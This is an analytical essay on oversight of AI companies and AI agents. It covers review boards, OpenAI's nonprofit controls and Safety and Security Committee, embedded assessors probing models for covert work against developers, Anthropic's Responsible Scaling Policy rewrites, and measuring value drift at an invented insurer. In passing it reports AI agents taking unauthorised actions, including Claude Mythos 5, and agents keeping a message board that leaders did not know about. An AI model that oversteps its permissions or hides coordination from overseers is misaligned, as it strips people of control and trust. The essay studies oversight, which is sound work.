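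Internal audit checks a company's controls on the board's behalf. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, its head reports to the board, which must approve that person's appointment and removal. An executive whose department is under review therefore can't dismiss the head of audit over an unwelcome finding. But the auditors may know little about AI agents, and those who hope to become managers have a reason to soften their criticism.

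No reviewer in the table is strong on all five points, so Marlow would do better to divide the work. Internal audit can find the breaches, a board committee can stop decisions, and outsiders can check a sample of the results.

### Three failures of advice and formal power

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

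Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a more established AI ethics board. In 2022, its members voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time. Public protest seems to have had more effect than the vote, though each member can protest by resigning only once.

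OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power, and in November 2023 it removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman had a deal to return and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, this episode set off the company's effort to restructure. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. Reviewers can use a smaller power, such as delaying one launch by a month, without risking the whole company.

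### From a finding to a change

Marlow's internal auditors sort the 24 decisions into three groups. Nine are the exceptions that the board's risk committee approved in advance, and the other 15 are breaches. A named manager must reverse any breach that Marlow can undo within 30 days, for less than $50,000 and without renegotiating a contract. Ten breaches meet those conditions, and the remaining five go to the board.

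| Group (invented) | Number | Example | Owner | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved exceptions | 9 | After a flood, the risk committee let reviews run late for 20 days | Secretary of the risk committee | The day the permission ends | The ordinary rule applies again |
| To reverse | 10 | A manager let agents close doubtful claims as "incomplete" | Head of claims | 30 days | Agents lose the authority to close those claims, and handlers take over |
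| For the board | 5 | A contract with an employer excludes its staff from human review | Chair of the risk committee | 60 days | Marlow starts offering those customers human review |

The owner should be one person, because each member of a team can assume someone else is dealing with the problem. The last column gives the default, which takes effect without further decision.

Companies often give findings an owner and a deadline but no default action that takes effect if the deadline is missed. Under the internal auditors' standards, auditors must then get an explanation from managers and consider whether to escalate the matter, but the breach continues in the meantime. Suppose Marlow's agents close 40 claims a week as "incomplete". If a default stops the practice after 30 days, about 170 more customers are affected, compared with 1,040 after six months of reminders and explanations.

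The head of claims could stall a default by replying that the matter is under consideration, so Marlow accepts only evidence that the practice has ended or a written request for the board to decide. The risk committee can extend a deadline once, by 30 days. The default must also be workable. If Marlow has no handlers free to take over from the agents, customers will wait weeks for an answer, and the board will probably cancel the default the first time it applies.

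Someone other than the owner should confirm that a breach has ended. Suppose the head of claims reports that all ten reversals are complete. The auditors read 20 recent files for each and find that two of the old practices continue. Those two findings stay open, and the default takes effect for both.

For the five remaining breaches, the board must either order a reversal or openly change the promise and give its reasons.

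### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

Few companies have given reviewers as much formal power as OpenAI, and much of the arrangement is public because the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated it. OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. After they intervened, it created a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

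Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit's control of the corporation depends on a special class of shares. While the nonprofit holds these shares, only its board can appoint the corporation's directors, and the board can also remove those directors. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or give other new shares a vote on directors. The nonprofit's board can give up the special shares. It must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens the shares' rights.

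The agreements strengthen the Safety and Security Committee in several ways besides the mission-only duty on safety issues and the committee's power to halt a release. But Not For Private Gain identifies gaps in what the public knows.

| | What the agreements provide | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The chair can observe all the corporation's board and committee meetings, and receives what its directors receive | Whether anyone told the committee about the events that led to the Hugging Face incident |
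| Staff and money | The corporation must supply reasonable resources free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | Whether the committee has any staff of its own |
| Power to stop | A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety actions | What the contract says, since OpenAI has not published it |
| Freedom to publish | The corporation must report publicly each year on its mission | Whether the committee can publish anything itself |
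| Protection | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which must warn California of material changes to its authority | How independent the nonprofit's board is, given its overlap with the corporation's |

According to the memorandum, the committee can at most require a release to be halted. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its right of approval may extend to training and testing, but only the unpublished contract could confirm that.

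Staffing may be the more immediate problem, because the committee is made up of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark doesn't prove that the nonprofit neglects oversight. However, Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people for grants and general operations, but found no one hired to oversee the corporation.

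The attorneys general are outside reviewers, and OpenAI can't dismiss them. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. These are strong protections, though advance notice of a change gives California only time to object, not the power to veto it.

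### The committee's two requests for delay

When the restructuring was completed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk case that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. He said that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

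So the committee does use its authority, but the testimony doesn't show whether it would win a serious dispute. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee has had its main powers since September 2024, so one or both requests may predate the restructuring. Waiting a week for a test to finish would do OpenAI little harm, but waiting three months while a competitor launched would be a conflict case. The committee's minutes might show whether either request came close to that. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they would have accepted anyway.

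### Directors who sit on both boards

Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it named Christiano about seven weeks early, on September 9. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. Public pressure may well have affected the timing, but Christiano was an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term,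 and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The overlap between the boards should matter less on safety than on other subjects, because both must put the mission first when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But the directors also decide what counts as a safety issue. If they treat a large contract or the budget for monitoring as an ordinary business matter, the corporation's board can weigh profit as usual.

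Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. These ties don't show that anyone put money before safety, and Altman is the only director who is an employee or manager. An outsider would need to know who stepped aside from which votes to judge the effect of these ties, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

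Directors who serve on both boards must be trained every year in their separate duties. The corporation's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an employee of the corporation helps teach the directors who oversee it when to overrule it.

### The annual mission report

The agreement with California also requires the corporation to publish reports, at least once a year, that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Not For Private Gain found no such reports in September 2026, when the first was not yet due. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December, over a year after the agreement took effect.

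The memorandum gives no calendar date for the report, so OpenAI may argue that the report is not late. It also has no default if the report doesn't appear. California could go to court, but that would be a drastic response to a missing document. A simple default would help, such as requiring the Safety and Security Committee to publish its own account if the corporation has published nothing by November 30.

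A duty to demonstrate progress is also an awkward test, because OpenAI might have gone backwards in a given year. Not For Private Gain asks for information on eight topics, including what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, how the committee learned of incidents, and how directors manage their two loyalties. For a values review, the most useful entry would be a list of the committee's interventions, with the date, length and reason for each. OpenAI could leave out the models' names if necessary.

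### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives part of its oversight to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When it announced the trust in 2023, it described five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. Trustees would elect their own successors, so executives could not fill the trust with allies. But Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This precaution is understandable because the arrangement is untested, but it leaves the trustees weakest when a decision would anger most investors.

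Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about one model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust more specific powers in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The power over reviewers is probably the most valuable, because Anthropic can't choose a lenient reviewer without the trustees' agreement.

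None of these three powers lets the trustees stop a model's release. To do that, they would have to persuade Anthropic's directors or use their appointments to change the board. OpenAI's committee therefore has more power to stop a release, but Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent company, which has an ordinary for-profit structure. Lévesque concludes that, despite their differences, the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Anthropic does face financial pressure. It reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. But Lévesque's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, unless the company expected to gain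 more from refusing than it lost. Nothing in the public record attributes that refusal to the trust, so the refusal is weak evidence that the structure works.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company still uses only internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which model tests do not cover. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants assessors to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

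On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
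| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | It sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

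Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face incident. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. This gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's executives, though its part-time members will need time and expertise to use it.

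Apollo has similar terms for redactions, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Its rule about conversations is stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

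Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw, because attackers could exploit it as soon as they read the report. Publishing a finding that managers ignored a warning carries no such danger, so assessors should not have to wait until the managers have dealt with the problem.

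### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

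OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. Apollo could still make its complaint public because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the pilot.

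OpenAI has good reasons for some restrictions, since its internal messages contain trade secrets and personal information, and few employees can see everything either. But these assessors can't message an employee without asking permission, as a colleague normally could, so the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the choice of credible assessors. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

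The pilot would be of little use to a values review even if the assessors had all the access they wanted to models and test results, because none of the four has the task of finding out why managers made their decisions. Anyone investigating why staff let a suspicious evaluation continue would want to interview them and read their messages from that day, and OpenAI restricts this kind of access most tightly. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also discourage staff from speaking freely.

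### Anthropic's pledge and the White House Accord

Altman's promise followed a similar pledge by Anthropic to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and NPR reports that the assessment caused concern in the field. This shows that an outsider can publish worrying findings about Anthropic, but not that METR had employee-level access. Anthropic's pledge, like OpenAI's, should be tested by checking whether assessors can choose what to examine, read internal messages and talk to staff without approval.

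OpenAI says its pilot meets a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

On December 3, the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to agree terms with their auditors before they know what the standards require. Each contract should let the auditor widen the work once the standards appear, and should require the company to give its board a reason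 if it dismisses the auditor early.

### Arrangements for ordinary companies

Few companies need a trust or a resident team of AI researchers. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which the Human Technology Institute produced with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, says that not every organisation needs a dedicated AI governance body. Boards are ultimately accountable for how their organisations use AI. They should work with management to map who is responsible for what, and be confident that decisions about AI fit the organisation's values.

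The guide cites a late-2025 survey of 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers, in which 32.5% of organisations reported using AI agents for at least one purpose. It also warns that suppliers build AI into their products and that employees use AI tools without formal approval. A map of responsibilities that covers only approved AI projects would miss both.

This advice suits Marlow, which already has an internal audit team and a risk committee. A new ethics board would give Marlow's managers more advice, and they don't act on the advice they already have. But the board "visibility" that the guide emphasises is not enough by itself, since directors can watch a problem for years without stopping it. Marlow therefore lets the risk committee suspend any of the AI agents' powers for 60 days without a vote of the full board. The committee also sets the review's budget two years ahead,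 so that nobody can cut it after an awkward report.

### Companies that grade their own work

Under most of these arrangements, the company still collects the evidence and decides who may see it. Critics say companies are grading their own work. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it says that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation".

In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its own compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It admitted that it had finished some evaluations three days after the required three-month interval, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders would probably never have discovered the delay. But Anthropic also judged for itself that its lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that rushing evaluations would make them worse, which may be right, but an outside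 reviewer could have tested that explanation before the company relaxed its rule.

Companies are partly right when they say that outsiders know too little to judge them. A newcomer may not recognise which of a hundred alerts is unusual, or know which meeting settled a question. But companies largely choose how much access outsiders get, so they can't fairly withhold their records and then dismiss an assessor as uninformed. Insiders can also know too little. For example, OpenAI leaders handled the July 5 incident without knowing about the agents' message board.

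An outsider can check insiders' work without repeating all of it. Marlow's own reviewers concluded that managers followed the promise in 48 conflict cases. If they were too generous in eight of those cases, and an outside lawyer rereads 12 of the 48 chosen at random, the chance of missing all eight is (36/48) × (35/47) × … × (29/41), or about 8%. At two hours a case, the check takes 24 hours, and one clear mistake would be a good reason to reread the rest.

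The lawyer must choose the sample, because otherwise Marlow could offer its 12 best cases. The lawyer should also check whether the reviewers left any decisions off Marlow's list of 240. This check should start from records the reviewers did not compile, such as supplier invoices and changes to the agents' permissions, and match each one to a decision on the list.

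## Telling a justified change of values from drift

Sometimes a values review finds that a decision was sound and the value is out of date. But companies also rewrite values to excuse decisions they have already made. The edited web page can look the same either way, so Marlow, the invented insurer, needs to work out which kind of change it is looking at.

An organisation can reword a value without changing its purpose. Marlow might replace "refused claims" with "refused, part-paid or closed claims", so that nobody can avoid a review by calling a refusal something else. Marlow would be changing the purpose if it decided that customers need fast answers more than human ones, and promised an automated second opinion within an hour.

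In value drift, the wording of a value stays the same while its practical meaning changes. For example, "reviewed by a person" might once have meant that someone spent an hour on the whole file, but after several busy periods it means that someone spends ninety seconds on the AI agent's summary, even though nobody ever proposed that change.

### How value drift happens, and how to measure it

Drift usually happens in steps that each look reasonable compared with the one before. NASA's engineers came to accept burnt seals on the space shuttle this way. AI can speed up drift, because changing one setting in Marlow's software changes what the promise means for every customer the same day. Reviewers who see the agent's conclusion first may also agree with it a little more often each month, until the review is a formality.

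This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in organisations that use AI. To get good evidence, researchers would need to follow the same kind of decision inside one organisation for several years, which companies rarely allow. The closest 2026 work studies published language. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) analysed what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that used the word "ethics" or a variant. They counted how often 75 groups of related words appeared each year, used software to find phrases with similar meanings, and read the articles on ethics and safety.

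| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics, 11 of them just once, compared with 31 of the 180 research publications (17.2%). Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment, which sidelined questions of justice. They call this ethics-washing, meaning the use of ethical language mainly for reputation.

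The counts don't support all of that. The word "ethics" was never common on the site, and its use peaked in 2024, so it did not decline. The counts are also raw totals, which rise when a company publishes more. The study did not compare OpenAI's words with its decisions, and the researchers leave that to later work.

Their finding about the word "policy" is the most useful for a values review. OpenAI used the word about as often in 2024 as in 2017, but in 2017 it was mostly a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. By 2024, it appeared in phrases such as "usage policy". A reviewer who only counted the word would have missed the change. The use of "safety" also changed, from phrases like "concrete safety problem" towards committees, checks and testing. That might be drift, or it might be because a research laboratory that starts selling products has more procedures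 to describe.

Marlow can measure drift more directly by deciding old cases again. Suppose it has 30 requests from 2023, and managers ordered a full reading of the file in 24 of them. Marlow removes the dates and outcomes and gives the same requests to today's managers, who order a full reading in only 15. They are more lenient than their predecessors in ten cases and stricter in one. If the standard hadn't changed, each of those 11 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Marlow's standard has almost certainly changed. The exercise can't show whether it changed for a good reason, such as better summaries, so someone should either propose the new standard openly or restore the old one.

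### Six questions for a proposed change

| Question | What it catches | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| What new fact supports the change? | Changes of convenience | There is always some new fact, and it may have little to do with the value |
| Would the organisation have accepted that reason in advance? | Reasons that somebody invented once the value became expensive | Nobody foresees every good reason, and a vague escape clause accepts almost any reason |
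| Who gains? | Self-interest that the proposal leaves out | Good changes also benefit someone |
| Did someone without that interest approve it? | Managers who excuse themselves | An independent person may know too little, or may only give advice |
| Does it take effect only after the decision that prompted it? | Rewriting a rule to permit a choice already under way | An emergency may justify acting at once, and a company can rewrite a rule well before it needs the permission |
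| Are the old text, the new text and the reasons public? | Quiet deletions | A company can be completely open about a bad change |

Suppose Marlow's head of claims wants to promise review "by a person or an independent AI system". The new evidence is a trial of an improved automated reviewer. Clinicians found 40 wrongful refusals in a batch of 400. The software caught 34 of them and Marlow's own reviewers caught 28. The two disagreed on 12 of the 40, with the software right in nine and the people right in three. Two equally good reviewers would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the software is better. If a trial four times as large gave the same proportions, that probability would fall below 0.1%.

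Better accuracy would justify the change only if accuracy was the purpose of the promise. If the directors who adopted it wrote that people catch mistakes, then software that catches more of them serves the same purpose. If they wrote that a customer should be able to argue with somebody who can take responsibility, the new wording does not serve that purpose, however well the software performs. When adopting a value, it helps to write down what evidence would be enough to change it.

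The claims department would save $380,000 a year, so the board's risk committee should decide, provided its members' pay does not depend on claims costs. If a contract for the software is already awaiting signature, Marlow should judge it by the old promise. Marlow should also honour the old promise until renewal for customers who bought insurance under it, because some may have chosen Marlow for that reason.

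Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because no procedure can make up for the lack of a good reason. Marlow can, however, fix a lack of independent approval by sending the proposal to the committee.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and what replaced it

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

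*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the history of an escape clause in a footnote. (They write for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, but give their own views.) In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

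Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied commitment to pause | A commitment to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
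| Plans for future safeguards | Outlined two levels ahead, with the higher level largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |
| Models that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such duty, and a single, higher threshold for automated research |
| Overall level of risk | No regular public assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |

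Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It changed its obligations for the future, when stricter safeguards would be more burdensome.

### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic said its old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing did not show they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own top security standard "currently not possible".

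Anthropic's central argument is about collective action. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the strongest models. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or even a pause. Karnofsky added that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. In this view, a good policy should be hard to change for a bad reason, but not every policy change should be hard.

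The critics' main complaint is that people relied on the promise. One critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. On this view, a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient never made one. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about reliance, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

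The critics can make their case from the document itself, without relying on private conversations, which are hard to check. Anthropic put the words "public commitment" at the front of the document and the exception in a footnote, so most people would have read the promise as firm.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was best, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't follow in practice. This is a good argument for admitting in February 2026 that the promise was unlikely to hold, but a weaker defence of dropping it, because the same argument would excuse any company that had stopped meaning what it said.

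They also object that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger serious, while a report in which the company admits high risk and defends the release anyway will attract far less attention. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might weaken theirs without becoming more transparent. They say Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should have been lobbying more for regulation.

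### Version 3.0 under the six questions

Some of the facts were new, since nobody knew in 2023 how ambiguous the tests would be or how little the US government would do. But Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it would probably struggle to meet the later requirements alone, so it already knew about the collective-action problem. It had hoped that governments would have solved the problem by the time those requirements applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the argument about a lone developer pausing while others race ahead, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

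The escape clause is the best evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted in advance. By late 2024 it had said that it might relax its strict safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to overtake it. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with looser safeguards and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. In 2023 Anthropic made an exception only for something close to a global emergency, so it would probably have rejected this change.

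Anthropic gains from the change because it can keep training and selling models when the old policy might have made it stop. It sold shares to the public nine months later, and investors would probably have paid less for a company that might have to halt. Critics have also pointed to personal interests, as Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These interests are a reason to want approval from somebody else, though they don't make the argument about collective action wrong.

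The approval was only partly independent. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake, but consultation does not give them a veto.

No single launch is known to have prompted the rewrite, but its timing is uncomfortable. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold. In the company's favour, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

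Anthropic does best on openness. It keeps every version of its policy online and wrote at length about what had failed. But Williams and Freund noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

According to these answers, Anthropic made the change openly and for serious reasons, some of them old, but it approved the change itself and benefited from it. This was not value drift, because people decided on the change and said so. It was also more than a rewording, because Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. It now aims to lower the risk from the whole industry, which may sometimes mean accepting more risk from its own models.

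### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July. In version 3.1, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over outside reviews. In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, it stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, explaining that some information had become too sensitive as the company grew.

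The threshold for automated AI research shows why a reviewer should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0, clarified it in 3.1 and revised it in 3.4. After the July change, the threshold did not count as crossed if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Each change has a sensible explanation, but values can also drift through a series of such changes.

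Anthropic still met the threshold after the redefinitions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of November 10 in which the company said it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A company that was changing the threshold only to avoid meeting it would be very unlikely to announce that it had met it.

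So far, Anthropic has also kept up the measures that replaced its old commitment. It published a long Risk Report in August. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on October 6 it finished building an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months before its target date. The goal wasn't trivial, since Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting it, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

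### Whether the value outlived the rule

With the commitment gone, it is easier to see whether Anthropic holds back models when no rule requires it to. In June 2026, the company argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, days before OpenAI paused some of its own work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

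Anthropic then revealed that it had also paused some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on September 2 that the pause covered unreleased models, lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

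On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several decisions that headlines tended to merge. The company paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

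The release pause is the best evidence that the value survived. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities and held the model back, as the old if-then commitment would have required. Version 3.4 contains no general duty to do this, so the company seems to have acted on its own judgment. It also didn't wait for an agreement among its rivals. That doesn't refute its argument about collective action, since a company can withstand a delay of weeks much more easily than one of years. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

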